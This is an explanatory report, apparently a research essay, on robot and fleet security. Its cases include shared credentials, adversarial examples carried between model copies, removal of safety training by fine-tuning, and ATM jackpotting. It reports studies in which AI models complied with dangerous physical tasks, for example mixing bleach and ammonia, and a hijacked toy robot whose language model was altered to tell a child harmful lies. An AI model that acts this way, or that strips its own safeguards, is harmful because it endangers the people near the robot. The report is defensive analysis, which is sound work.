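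Keeping the model in the cloud stops a thief from copying the weights out of a captured robot, but an attacker who takes over the connection can hurt whoever is standing next to the robot. Stolen weights mainly hurt the company that trained the model, so a maker that considers only its own losses may choose the cloud more often than its customers would.

Splitting the AI between the robot and the cloud is usually the better compromise. The robot should carry whatever it needs to balance, avoid people and stop safely without a connection. These skills are rarely the most valuable part of the AI. The expensive general model can stay in the cloud if the job allows it.

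Robots may soon be able to do more jobs without the cloud. In December 2026, Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, by 60%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The smaller versions run on a robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original, and score higher than the original on three public benchmarks. Customers will like robots that respond quickly and work anywhere. If makers of closed models also start running them on the robot, a stolen robot will more often contain a model worth copying.

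## What does one captured robot give away about the others?

A stolen key or model does much more damage if it also works against robots the thief has never touched. This can happen when robots share a credential, a flaw or an AI model. Makers know how to avoid sharing credentials, and doing so is fairly cheap. Shared flaws keep turning up, often in the maker's cloud service rather than in the robot. Once a thief has a copy of a model that the whole fleet runs, there is no proven way to protect the other robots.

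### What a shared key costs

A credential is a secret, such as a password or a digital certificate, that a robot uses to prove its identity to a server. If a maker builds the same credential into every unit, anyone who extracts it from one robot can pose as any of the others.

As a made-up example, suppose an attacker has to spend $50,000 to open one robot and extract its key. If 10,000 robots share that key, the attacker has spent $5 for each robot exposed. If every robot has its own key, exposing all 10,000 would cost $500 million at the same price per robot. Later robots would be cheaper to open than the first, because the attacker would already have the equipment and know where to look. But the attacker would still have to get hold of each robot, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the expense.

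Some makers use the same credentials for many robots. IOActive describes a fleet of robot lawnmowers that anyone could reach with a single set of credentials built into the product.

A company that provides online services to a robot maker may have an even more powerful key. In 2025 Unitree said that hackers had obtained the management key of an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The company said newer models such as the Go2 were unaffected. Making a robot harder to open does not protect a key stored on a contractor's servers.

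### How one Shark vacuum opened the others

Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate rather than a shared key. The certificate that tokay0 extracted correctly identified the vacuum it came from, but the cloud service let him use it to access other vacuums too. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, who called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication means checking who is asking, and authorisation means deciding what they may do.

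Shuttleworth described several weaknesses that might each have looked minor. The vacuum protected the certificate poorly, so someone with physical access could extract it. The cloud service then accepted that certificate for other people's vacuums, which ran the commands they received with too few checks.

CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) reports that tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum to take control of a second vacuum he owned, a different model, and drive it around.

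Of the 1.5 million vacuums belonging to other people that tokay0 saw in one region of Amazon's cloud, about 674,000 gave an answer associated with the feature that runs commands. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) explains that he saw the vacuums communicating with the cloud but did not break into them or test them individually. The 674,000 figure is therefore an estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could have reached in that region, and nobody is known to have hacked any of them.

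The true number could be higher because Amazon has 39 such regions, but tokay0 wrote that the exact figure is hard to estimate, according to Malwarebytes. He also found a Shark vacuum with older firmware that would not have worked as a starting point, because its certificate had stricter permissions. SharkNinja may therefore have introduced the mistake later, when it changed how it set up new vacuums.

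SharkNinja acknowledged his report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when he published his findings, without the attack code, on 13 July. The fix came a week later. It changed only the cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The fix shows how easy it can be to protect a fleet by limiting what each certificate can do. After 20 July, a certificate taken from one vacuum should no longer have worked on the others, though the vacuums themselves were no harder to open.

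Other shared flaws are in the robots themselves. For example, IEEE Spectrum reported that a wireless flaw in Unitree robots could let an attack spread from one robot to the next.

### Fleets that fell without an opened robot

The DJI case looks similar to the Shark case, but the attacker needed even less. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal got into nearly 7,000 Romo vacuums with a security token meant to prove that he owned his own. The same credentials gave him live video, microphone audio and maps, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He told The Verge, which contacted DJI, and the company has reportedly fixed the problem (Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026)).

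Azdoufal needed his own vacuum, but none of these accounts describes him opening it. If this counts as capture at all, he did it only by buying the vacuum as an ordinary customer.

In October 2026, The Verge reported that Azdoufal had also got into the systems of Energize Lab, which makes a talking robot toy called Eiliko. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

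To test whether this worked on a new customer, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then remotely changed the toy's memory and how its language model responded. The robot told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to all 68,000 robots at once, but the demonstration involved only one.

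There is no sign that Azdoufal had to open a robot to do this. Better tamper resistance might have delayed tokay0, but it would probably have done little to stop Azdoufal in either case, because DJI and Energize Lab had left the weakness in their online services, which tamper-resistant hardware does not protect.

### When every robot runs the same model

Good credentials and careful servers don't protect the model that the robots share. An image altered to fool the model is called an *adversarial example*, and the changes can be too slight for a person to notice. Such an image is much easier to design for an attacker who has the weights from a captured robot, because they can calculate which changes will shift the model's answer the most.

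*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in phone apps. An app store sends the same model to every user, so an attacker can take the app apart on one phone and prepare attacks on all the others. The usual defences assume that the attacker has never seen the model. One of them, adversarial training, trains the model on altered images so that it resists them better. It stopped none of the attacks when the attacker had a copy of the model.

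The researchers' defence, VeilNN, gives each user a slightly different model. It adds extra units, makes small changes to the weights that are meant to be irreversible, and splits, inserts and merges layers. Each copy should still work, but an image designed to fool one copy should be less likely to fool another.

They tested VeilNN on image-recognition models of four kinds, from a simple network called an MLP to the more modern ResNet and Vision Transformer, with five methods of attack. Success depended heavily on what the attacker had:

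- With the original model, from which the maker produced all the altered copies, the attacks fooled the copies 80.03% of the time.
- With only one altered copy, they fooled the other copies 45.51% of the time.

At VeilNN's recommended settings, an average of 49.19% of attacks failed, so about half still worked. The altered models also lost an average of 3.29% in accuracy on their ordinary task. Retraining the model separately for each user, the more obvious way to make the copies differ, stopped 44.29% of the weakest attacks and 29.83% of the strongest, compared with 56.92% and 35.29% for VeilNN.

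The results are better than those of adversarial training but much worse than what separate keys achieve. Suppose that in the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, an image designed with one robot's model fools 45.51% of the others. The attacker's 50,000 dollars would then expose about 4,550 robots, at roughly 11 dollars each. The price per robot would be 5 dollars if they all shared one model and 50,000 dollars if each had its own key.

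Zhang and colleagues did not test any robots, and none of the models they tested planned or controlled a movement. Phones are a fair stand-in insofar as the maker sends the same model to many devices and each user controls their own device. But the tests used digital images, whereas an attacker would usually have to put a real object in front of a robot's camera, where the angle, distance or light could spoil the effect. A robot also takes in new images many times a second, so a single misreading may pass before it does any harm.

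The study also counted any wrong answer as a success. That is reasonable if the danger is a robot failing to recognise a person, but too generous if the attacker needs a specific mistake to make the robot do something in particular. For all these reasons, the percentages probably don't carry over to robots, though the basic problem does. Someone with a captured robot can also test a real object on it as often as they like before using the object on another robot, an advantage the study did not measure.

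A thief who lacks an exact copy of the model may be able to design attacks using an imitation. Oesch and colleagues note that attacks designed for one model often work on others trained for the same task, even if their internal structure differs. They also warn that attackers could degrade a model so that it goes wrong only under certain conditions. Operators might find this harder to notice than an attack that disables the robots.

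### Limiting the damage

Oesch and colleagues assume that an attacker with enough resources will get something out of a captured device, and want makers to limit how useful that is. Every device should have its own credentials, which should give it no more authority than it needs. The Shark case shows why both are necessary. Separate credentials also let a maker cancel one stolen robot's access without cutting off the other robots.

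They add that no device should be able to sign software for the fleet. The maker digitally signs updates with a private key, and a robot needs only the matching public key to check that an update is genuine. If the maker also leaves the private key on the robot, anyone who extracts it can sign malicious software that secure boot on every other robot will accept.

Shared flaws are harder to prevent, since a maker can't remove a flaw it doesn't know about. Shuttleworth recommends testing the whole product, because separate tests of the firmware, cloud permissions and credential storage could each miss how serious their flaws are in combination. He also advises makers not to store sensitive information that the product doesn't need.

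Giving each robot a different model is the least proven of these defences. A maker can vary the training data, the structure of the network or the random numbers that training starts from. But the retraining results suggest that different weights do not guarantee different weaknesses, and two models with different weights can even behave identically. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 4 and then by 1.5. Changing the weights in this way might make them harder to measure from outside, but Oesch and colleagues point out that it does nothing against adversarial examples.

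Researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses so that combining them produces one system that is harder to fool. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether this training also protects a fleet in which each robot runs only one of the models. They propose testing this directly by extracting one or more models, using them to design attacks, and measuring how often the attacks work on robots the attacker has not seen.

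They also expect the protection to weaken as the attacker captures more robots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a maker divides a large fleet equally among ten models, and that an attack on one never works on another. One captured robot exposes 10% of the fleet. Five robots taken at random expose about 41% on average, ten expose 65% and twenty expose 88%, because some of the additional robots run models the attacker doesn't yet have. Real attacks do carry over between models, so the true figures would be worse. Zhang and colleagues see a related danger in their own method, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the original model by comparing the altered models from several devices. In their tests, the original was the most useful model for an attacker to have. They change the layers as well as the weights partly to make this reconstruction harder.

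Using more models across the fleet would be a stronger defence, but the maker has to train, check and update each one. For robots that work near people, this could mean repeating the safety tests for each model. Each model also has to be hard to fool, because variety doesn't protect robots running a model the attacker already has. Variety also doesn't stop an attack that uses a key or firmware bug the robots share.

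A *fingerprint* is a hidden mark, different in every robot's model, that lets a maker who finds a stolen copy work out which robot it came from. A watermark that is the same in every copy can show only which company made the model. Oesch and colleagues say that a fingerprint must not point to the wrong device, and that it must survive further training, attempts to shrink or imitate the model, and attackers who compare several copies to find the differences. Even a perfect fingerprint does not stop someone from using the model in private, where the maker will never see it. It also identifies a robot rather than a person, so if the robot was stolen, the fingerprint may lead only to its owner.

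## Can a holder remove a robot's safety limits or put it to another use?

A holder who controls all of a robot's software can remove any safety limit that exists only in that software. A separate safety controller, if the robot has one, may still work, and the robot's strength and weight still limit what it can do. But in most public cases of misuse, nobody seems to have needed to remove a limit, because the robot already did what its user wanted.

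### The layers of robot safety

A robot can have up to five layers of safety. First, the AI model may refuse a harmful instruction because of how its developer trained it. Other software then checks the actions the robot plans to take. Control software limits the robot's speed and force and where it can go. Some robots, mostly industrial ones, also have a *safety-rated controller*, a separate computer or circuit that meets a strict reliability standard and stops the motors when, for example, someone presses the emergency button. The last layer is the robot's body, whose strength and weight limit the harm it can do.

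| Layer | Who normally changes it | Can it survive a holder who controls the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's developer | Not if the holder has the weights or can install another model |
| Checks on planned actions | The maker or operator | Not if they run on the robot |
| Speed, force and location limits | The maker, installers and technicians | Not if ordinary software enforces them |
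| Safety-rated controller | Installers and technicians with special access | Often, but a holder can also tamper with the hardware |
| Strength and weight | The designer | Yes, but a holder can attach things to the body |

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes two kinds of checks on a robot's planned actions. Some hand control to a person when the robot is unsure, and others automatically steer it away from hazards. Both help only while they are switched on. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call similar filters for models that anyone can download "trivial" for users to disable. The filter should be just as easy to disable on a captured robot that carries both the filter and the model.

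Keeping the safety checks off the robot doesn't fully solve the problem. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes a ground robot whose safety rules are stored on a nearby server, along with the list of actions its planner may use. Someone who takes only the robot can't edit those rules, but the rules stay behind on the server and no longer protect the people around the robot.

Makers can change many speed, force and location limits remotely. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying in most restricted areas of the United States and began warning pilots instead. Russian developers, acting without DJI's consent, have distributed altered firmware that lifts some of its drones' flight restrictions for use in the war in Ukraine.

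A safety-rated controller is harder to defeat because the robot's main computer can't overrule it. This protects well against a remote attacker, but a holder can reach the controller itself. Such controllers are also less suited to humanoids, because an industrial arm is usually safest when it stops, whereas a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone.

Limits set by the robot's hardware are the most dependable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software limits an arm to 50 newtons of force, but its motors can produce 400. A holder who removes the limit gets an arm eight times as strong. If the motors can produce only 60 newtons, removing the limit adds 20%. But a maker can't use weak motors in a robot that has to lift patients or car parts. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* treats it as an open question how much safety makers can move from software into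 hardware.

### Why threat models include maintenance access

Technicians sometimes need to change a robot's safety limits, for example to move it with its guards open, recalibrate it after replacing a motor, or set a new boundary when the owner moves it to another room. The maker has to give them a way to do this, and anyone else who gets the same access can change the limits too. Threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how, therefore include maintenance access.

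Surve and colleagues cite experiments on industrial robot controllers in which researchers undermined basic safety properties by altering firmware or settings. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists a person with sustained physical access to the robot as one of six kinds of adversary.

An altered limit can be hard to notice. The robot may behave normally until the moment when the limit would have prevented an injury, and by then someone else may be using it. A maker could reserve all maintenance for its own staff, but owners would then depend on the maker for every repair. (Car makers have the same dispute with owners who alter their own vehicles.)

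### How often models refuse

Trained refusals are weak protection even when nobody has tampered with the robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading general-purpose models five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they controlled it.

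The results on a real robot were similar. Six models that directed the robot's grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. When three of them controlled the joints directly, they refused in 41% of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but refused none on the real robot.

Most often the models failed to recognise the dangerous object, but sometimes they recognised it and did not account for the consequences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour them together. The researchers used only one wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other requests. But the choice of wording can't explain such a large gap between text and action.

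Many robots run on a vision-language-action model instead. Karne and Balaji (2026) point out in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* that such a model outputs only movements and can't refuse in words, so the checks on harmful requests are mostly outside it. A developer can still train the model not to carry out certain instructions. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a test of this on a real robot arm running π0, with 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed 39.6% of the hazardous tasks. When the training also included refusals, it completed 0.4%, and its success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% without refusal training and 47.4% with it).

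A robot may also need to stop after it has started. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) argues that a model must be able to suppress a prohibited action at any stage and do something else that suits the robot's current state. A robot that is already holding a knife, for example, can't just freeze or let go. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded from the general-purpose models on the real robot came mid-task.

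Safety training is more expensive for robots than for chatbots. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers have to collect feedback from physical trials, and a model that tries something unsafe while learning can cause real damage.

### Training that resists alteration

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training by training it further. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim of defence research is to make this slow and expensive. Nearly all the research concerns language models.

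Researchers measure resistance to tampering in training steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly. A defence that lasts 1,000 steps takes an attacker more work to break than one that lasts 50.

In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on harmful topics no longer resembles what it was before, while its activity on harmless topics stays the same.

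Attackers can undo the best ordinary safety training within dozens of steps of further training, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers of defences against this often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps. More durable defences tend to make the model less knowledgeable and fluent. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

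Part of the gap between claims and outside tests comes from how researchers test their own defences. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that they use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It offers a common test and applies it to 21 language models with nine kinds of tampering. A robot maker should therefore give little weight to a resistance figure that comes only from the defence's inventors.

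### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something dangerous, a holder can't get it from the model just by removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and measured the effect with questions on related but harmless biology.

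The filter had two stages. A program first looked for technical terms from a list, and passed about 92% of the documents without further review. A small AI model could judge the rest, and doing so took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the total.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss in the models' other abilities. The researchers then trained the models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences.

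Filtering also withstood harmless changes. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of weapons. This matters for robots because owners and installers often adapt a general model to a particular job, and they could remove fragile safety training by accident.

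The method has serious limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues point out themselves:

- **Supplied information.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant text. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences withstood the researchers' strongest attack.
- **Persistence.** The attacks took about 17 hours, and a holder with a captured robot has months. The researchers think that finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.
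- **Scale.** The models were small, handled only text and were much weaker than leading ones.
- **Kind of harm.** Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, but not for tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests.

The last limit is probably the most important for robots. A robot rarely needs secret knowledge to hurt someone. Stabbing uses much the same movements as cutting bread, and a robot that can carry a box to a person can also push the box into them. Removing every movement that could cause harm would make the robot useless. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and most of a robot's dangerous abilities are of this kind. Filtering might do more against a narrow skill that few customers need, such as handling firearms.

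### Has anyone tested this on robots?

There seems to be no published test of whether a robot's control model can resist deliberate retraining. The closest work is on *unlearning*, which means removing a behaviour that a model has already learned. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) tried this in *VLA-Forget* on two robot models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST (a version of π0).

They found that unwanted behaviour was spread across the parts of the model that process images, connect them to language and choose actions. Changing only one part left some of it in place, so their method changes all three in turn. They also train the model to keep its other skills. On one set of robot data, OpenVLA then produced unsafe or prohibited behaviour in 5% of tests and succeeded at 78% of its tasks. A cruder method reached the same 5%, but left the model succeeding at only 40% of its tasks.

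Ranjan and Polyzou also checked whether the unsafe behaviour came back when they compressed the model, as a maker might do to fit it on a robot's computer. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 6% with moderate compression and to 8% with heavy compression. The increases were small, but nobody was trying to restore the behaviour. Ranjan and Polyzou don't guarantee that their method erases the behaviour, and they tested it only on standard benchmark tasks. The method may be useful for correcting a robot's mistakes, but the tests so far don't show that it would protect against a holder.

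### Robots put to other uses

People have been attaching weapons to ordinary drones for years. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones that anyone could buy. Both armies in Ukraine have done the same with DJI's camera drones. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both sides kept getting its drones through other sellers.

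People later mounted weapons on robot dogs. In 2021 the American art group MSCHF bought a Boston Dynamics Spot, mounted a paintball gun on it and let people steer it over the internet. In 2022 a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher appeared at a Russian arms fair. It looked like a model that Unitree sold to consumers. In 2024 an Ohio company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420.

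Some makers accept the arming of their robots and others oppose it. In 2021, Ghost Robotics showed its Vision 60 with another company's rifle mounted on its back. A year later, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but that promise does not bind the people who buy them.

None of these uses obviously required anyone to defeat the robot's AI. A drone can carry a grenade without exceeding its speed limit, and a robot dog's balance controller handles a gun like any other load. Better refusals by the model would matter more if the robot chose its own targets or took instructions in ordinary language. When a person steers and fires, the model may never receive a request it could refuse.

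Police in Cologne seized an unarmed humanoid robot in October 2026. It was about 120 centimetres tall, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). Police said its suspected owner and a 19-year-old companion were controlling it when it touched a 16-year-old girl and made thrusting movements toward her. The two allegedly filmed and streamed the incident. Police named both as suspects but had not charged them when the report came out on 13 October. Videos online show one of the men shouting at the robot and pulling it back after it made sexual gestures.

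A police spokesman said investigators were examining whether someone had programmed the robot's movements in advance or controlled them live. CBS News reported a day later that investigators were still trying to establish whether the two had deliberately controlled the robot. If someone was steering it live, the case resembles the misuse of any remote-controlled machine. If someone had programmed the movements, a check on planned actions might in principle have stopped them, but only if it could identify an ordinary gesture as harassment in that setting.

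### Why not just buy a robot?

The main objection to worrying about captured robots is that a wrongdoer can buy one instead. MSCHF bought its Spot, the drones in Mosul and Ukraine were on general sale, and the Cologne robot apparently belonged to one of the suspects. A buyer gets a manual, a charger and as much time as they like, and doesn't risk being caught stealing. They also don't have to remove a model's refusals if they can download another model that has none.

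For small robots sold to the public, the objection is largely right. Making them harder to open might protect the maker's secrets and the rest of the fleet, but it would do little to stop someone from using their own robot to hurt people. Limiting how strong the robot's body is would help more, because the limit applies to buyers and thieves alike.

The objection is weaker for robots that aren't on general sale, such as military ones. Any safety limits on such a robot are also more likely to matter, because it may be faster and sturdier than a consumer model or already carry a weapon.

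A strong robot, such as a factory arm, can kill someone with an ordinary movement, and people work beside it because they trust its safety limits. A dishonest repairer or employee could alter it without stealing anything. An attacker with enough money could buy a similar arm instead, but it wouldn't already be beside the intended victims.

Other robots are valuable to an attacker because they already have access to a place and people there are used to them. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can open locked doors and the nurses ignore it when it passes. An attacker would get neither that access nor the staff's trust by buying an identical robot, but would get both by altering the hospital's own robot overnight and putting it back, at least until the operator noticed.

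There seems to be no public case of someone stealing or secretly altering a robot and then using it to injure people. The reply to the objection therefore relies on what such robots could do, while several real incidents support the objection.

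## What do cash machines show about guarding a computer in a public place?

Cash machines are computers that banks have kept in public places for decades, so the record of attacks on them is much longer than the record for robots. Criminals rarely need to break into the strongest part of a cash machine, because they can take over a weaker part that sends it commands.

### A strong safe that obeys a weaker box

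A typical cash machine has two compartments. One is a safe that holds the notes and the dispenser, which counts them and pushes them out. The other holds an ordinary computer, usually running Windows, which reads the card, contacts the bank and sends the dispenser the amount to pay out. The computer's compartment is much easier to open than the safe, partly because technicians often need to get into it.

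*Jackpotting* means making a cash machine pay out without a valid transaction. The safe stays locked and the dispenser works as designed, but the order to pay comes from a criminal. The bank or other owner loses the money, because it doesn't come out of any customer's account.

A cash machine holds between a couple of thousand dollars and $50,000, according to the Atlanta Fed (2022), a branch of the US central bank. Some evidently hold more, since two men allegedly took about $76,000 from one in Nevada in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two Men Indicted for Alleged Roles in ATM Jackpotting Scheme*.

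### From a conference stage to organised crime

Barnaby Jack, a researcher at IOActive, made jackpotting famous in July 2010. He got two cash machines to dispense notes on stage at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, one through a physical attack and the other remotely, according to iTnews' *Australian researcher uses flaws to force ATMs to spit out cash*. He had bought both machines online. Discover reports that he had studied models from four companies and found a serious flaw in every one. Jack had planned to give the talk a year earlier, but his employer at the time cancelled it after a manufacturer intervened, according to Schneier's *The ATM Vulnerability You Won't Hear About*.

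Jack wrote in the summary of his 2010 Black Hat talk, *Jackpotting Automated Teller Machines Redux*, that most attacks until then involved copying customers' cards or stealing the whole machine. In 2013 the security company Symantec detected Ploutus, malware that criminals were using to empty machines across Mexico (Greig, *Five plead guilty in latest federal ATM jackpotting case*, 2026). By January 2018 the problem had reached the United States, where the U.S. Secret Service alerted financial institutions (*Secret Service Warns of Sophisticated ATM Jackpotting Attack*, 2018).

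Criminals still use the Ploutus malware. The FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026) warns that the malware works on different manufacturers' machines with very little change, because it exploits the Windows system they run. One flaw can therefore affect machines from several makers if they build on the same software.

The FBI counted 1,900 jackpotting incidents in the United States from 2020 to February 2026. More than 700 of them were in 2025, and those cost over 20 million dollars, or very roughly 28,000 dollars each. The FBI's notice doesn't break down the earlier years. ATMIA's *New Trends in ATM Fraud* (2024) cites Secret Service reports of about 200 attacks in 2023 and more than 300 by early November 2024, with losses of about 6 million dollars in each period. The two agencies may count differently, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.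 In August 2026, the FBI's director put total losses since 2021 at over 58 million dollars.

In a review published by ATM Marketplace, one manufacturer reported a different trend. It called the rise in 2024 "unprecedented" but said that attacks had become less frequent in 2025. The manufacturer may have been counting attacks in other countries or only those on its own machines.

American prosecutors blame much of the crime on a network linked to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the United States has designated a terrorist organisation. They had charged 54 people by December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Tren De Aragua Members and Leaders Indicted*, and 120 by October 2026. One man received eight years in prison in August 2026, and two others received six and a half years each. Williams (2026), in *Alleged Venezuelan gang member pleads guilty in ATM theft scheme*, reports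 that another alleged member pleaded guilty in November over thefts in five New England states.

The FBI says that Anibal Alexander Canelon Aguirre created the ATM malware Ploutus. *Alleged ATM malware creator appears in Nebraska court after arrest* (Greig, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in October and that independent experts who have followed the malware for years can't confirm that he wrote it. Aguirre and others allegedly took more than $5.4 million in 117 attacks over less than two years. In the alleged attacks, he typically sent other people to open the machines and then installed the malware remotely.

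If that account is right, the people standing at the machine didn't need to know much about computers. Someone who steals a robot could also get help from a remote specialist, so the robot's maker shouldn't assume that a thief is limited to their own skills.

### What the industry did about it

Banks and manufacturers have adopted several defences, though not on every machine. Disk encryption makes it hard for someone who gets hold of the computer's disk to read or alter the software on it. An authenticated link lets the dispenser check that an order comes from the machine's own computer. But if malware is already running on that computer, the dispenser will accept the malware's orders as genuine, so the machine also needs a way to check its own software, such as secure boot.

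The FBI also recommends alarms, extra barriers, cameras, and an automatic shutdown when a machine detects a combination of warning signs. The inspector general of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, advises banks to give every machine its own key. With a standard lock, one key opens many machines, and a credential shared by a whole fleet of robots creates the same problem.

Some evidence suggests that alarms work. In October 2025 an alarm brought police to a credit union's machine in Dubuque, Iowa, after suspects opened it. Cameras, the machine's logs and licence-plate readers helped investigators identify and arrest four people, according to CU Times (2026). In December 2025 a group tried to jackpot machines in two Kansas towns, but both attempts failed and set off alarms, and police arrested the men days later. Prosecutors say the Tren de Aragua crews opened machines and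 then waited nearby to see whether anyone responded, presumably because they thought an alarm could stop them.

These are individual cases, and police are more likely to publicise arrests than failures. According to broader Justice Department figures reported by TechRound, the network took over 6 million dollars and tried to take at least 1.74 million more. At least a fifth of the money it tried to steal therefore stayed in the machines, though the figures don't show which defences protected it.

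Europe has better statistics. The European Association for Secure Transactions (EAST), an industry body, counts malware and other attacks on cash machines' electronics. ATM Marketplace's *ATM logical attacks, losses across Europe soar 230 percent in 2017* (2018) and Finextra's *European ATM losses from Black Box fraud pass the €1 million mark* report some of its results.

| Period | Attacks in Europe | Reported by |
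|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58 | ATM Marketplace |
| 2017 | 192 | ATM Marketplace |
| 2018 | 157 | ATM Marketplace |
| First half of 2019 | 35 | Finextra |
| First half of 2020 | 129 | Finextra |
| First half of 2021 | 33 | Finextra |
| First half of 2022 | 6 | Finextra |

The most useful result is from early 2019, when EAST believed that all but one jackpotting attempt had failed. Arrests could explain a fall in attempts, but not why the remaining ones failed. EAST's director credited the industry's work on prevention. But a year later, attacks had more than tripled and losses had risen from almost nothing to just over a million euros. The defences probably helped, but criminals evidently still found machines they could empty.

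Some criminals may also switch to other crimes. EAST counted twice as many fraud attacks at European terminals in 2024 as the year before, mostly simpler tricks such as trapping customers' cards or cash. But total losses fell by 59%, according to nocash.ro's *European terminal fraud attacks double* (2025), so the defences may still have been useful even if jackpotting gangs did switch.

### Why old machines stay exposed

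Cash machines often stay in service for ten years or more, so their software may predate the attacks it has to resist. When Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in 2014, most of the world's cash machines were still running it. Replacing the software can require new hardware and a technician's visit to every machine. A large bank can plan for this, but a shop with one machine may not think it worth the money.

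Defences on newer machines can make older ones more attractive targets. The federal prosecutor in the Kansas case said the group had picked machines it thought had a more vulnerable design. The FDIC OIG says the most common targets are stand-alone machines in rural areas, where help may take longer to arrive.

Robots could have the same problem. A maker may fix a weakness in its newest robots while thousands of older ones keep working in warehouses and homes. The maker can sometimes update the older robots' software remotely, but it can't replace their chips that way. A thief looking for a key or a copy of the AI model can choose the oldest robot that still contains one.

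### Certified and still insecure

Buyers can rarely judge a device's security, so they rely on certificates. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) tested how reliable those certificates were. They studied two widely used payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, into which shoppers insert a card and type a PIN. Both had passed security certification and had sensors meant to detect tampering.

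The researchers showed that someone with basic technical skills could still collect card details and PINs. Several assumptions had failed:

- **Where the secrets were.** The sensors protected some parts of the terminal well, but card details and PINs also travelled between the card and the terminal, where the protection was poor. The University of Cambridge, where the researchers worked, explains that this data was not encrypted.
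- **What an attack would cost.** An attack should have cost 25,000 dollars, but according to ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, it needed only a few everyday items and took minutes with practice.
- **That good parts make a good whole.** Most of the individual protections worked as intended. The weakness came from how the designers had combined encryption, physical protection and rules for using the terminals.

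Drimer and colleagues concluded that the certification process was as unsatisfactory as the terminals, and they blamed incentives in particular. A manufacturer typically chose and paid the laboratory that evaluated its product, so a laboratory known to be strict risked losing business. The banks and shops that bought the terminals could cite the certificate, while the customers who stood to lose money had no say in the choice of terminal or laboratory. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson again attributed the weaknesses to both the design and the certification process in a later article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009).

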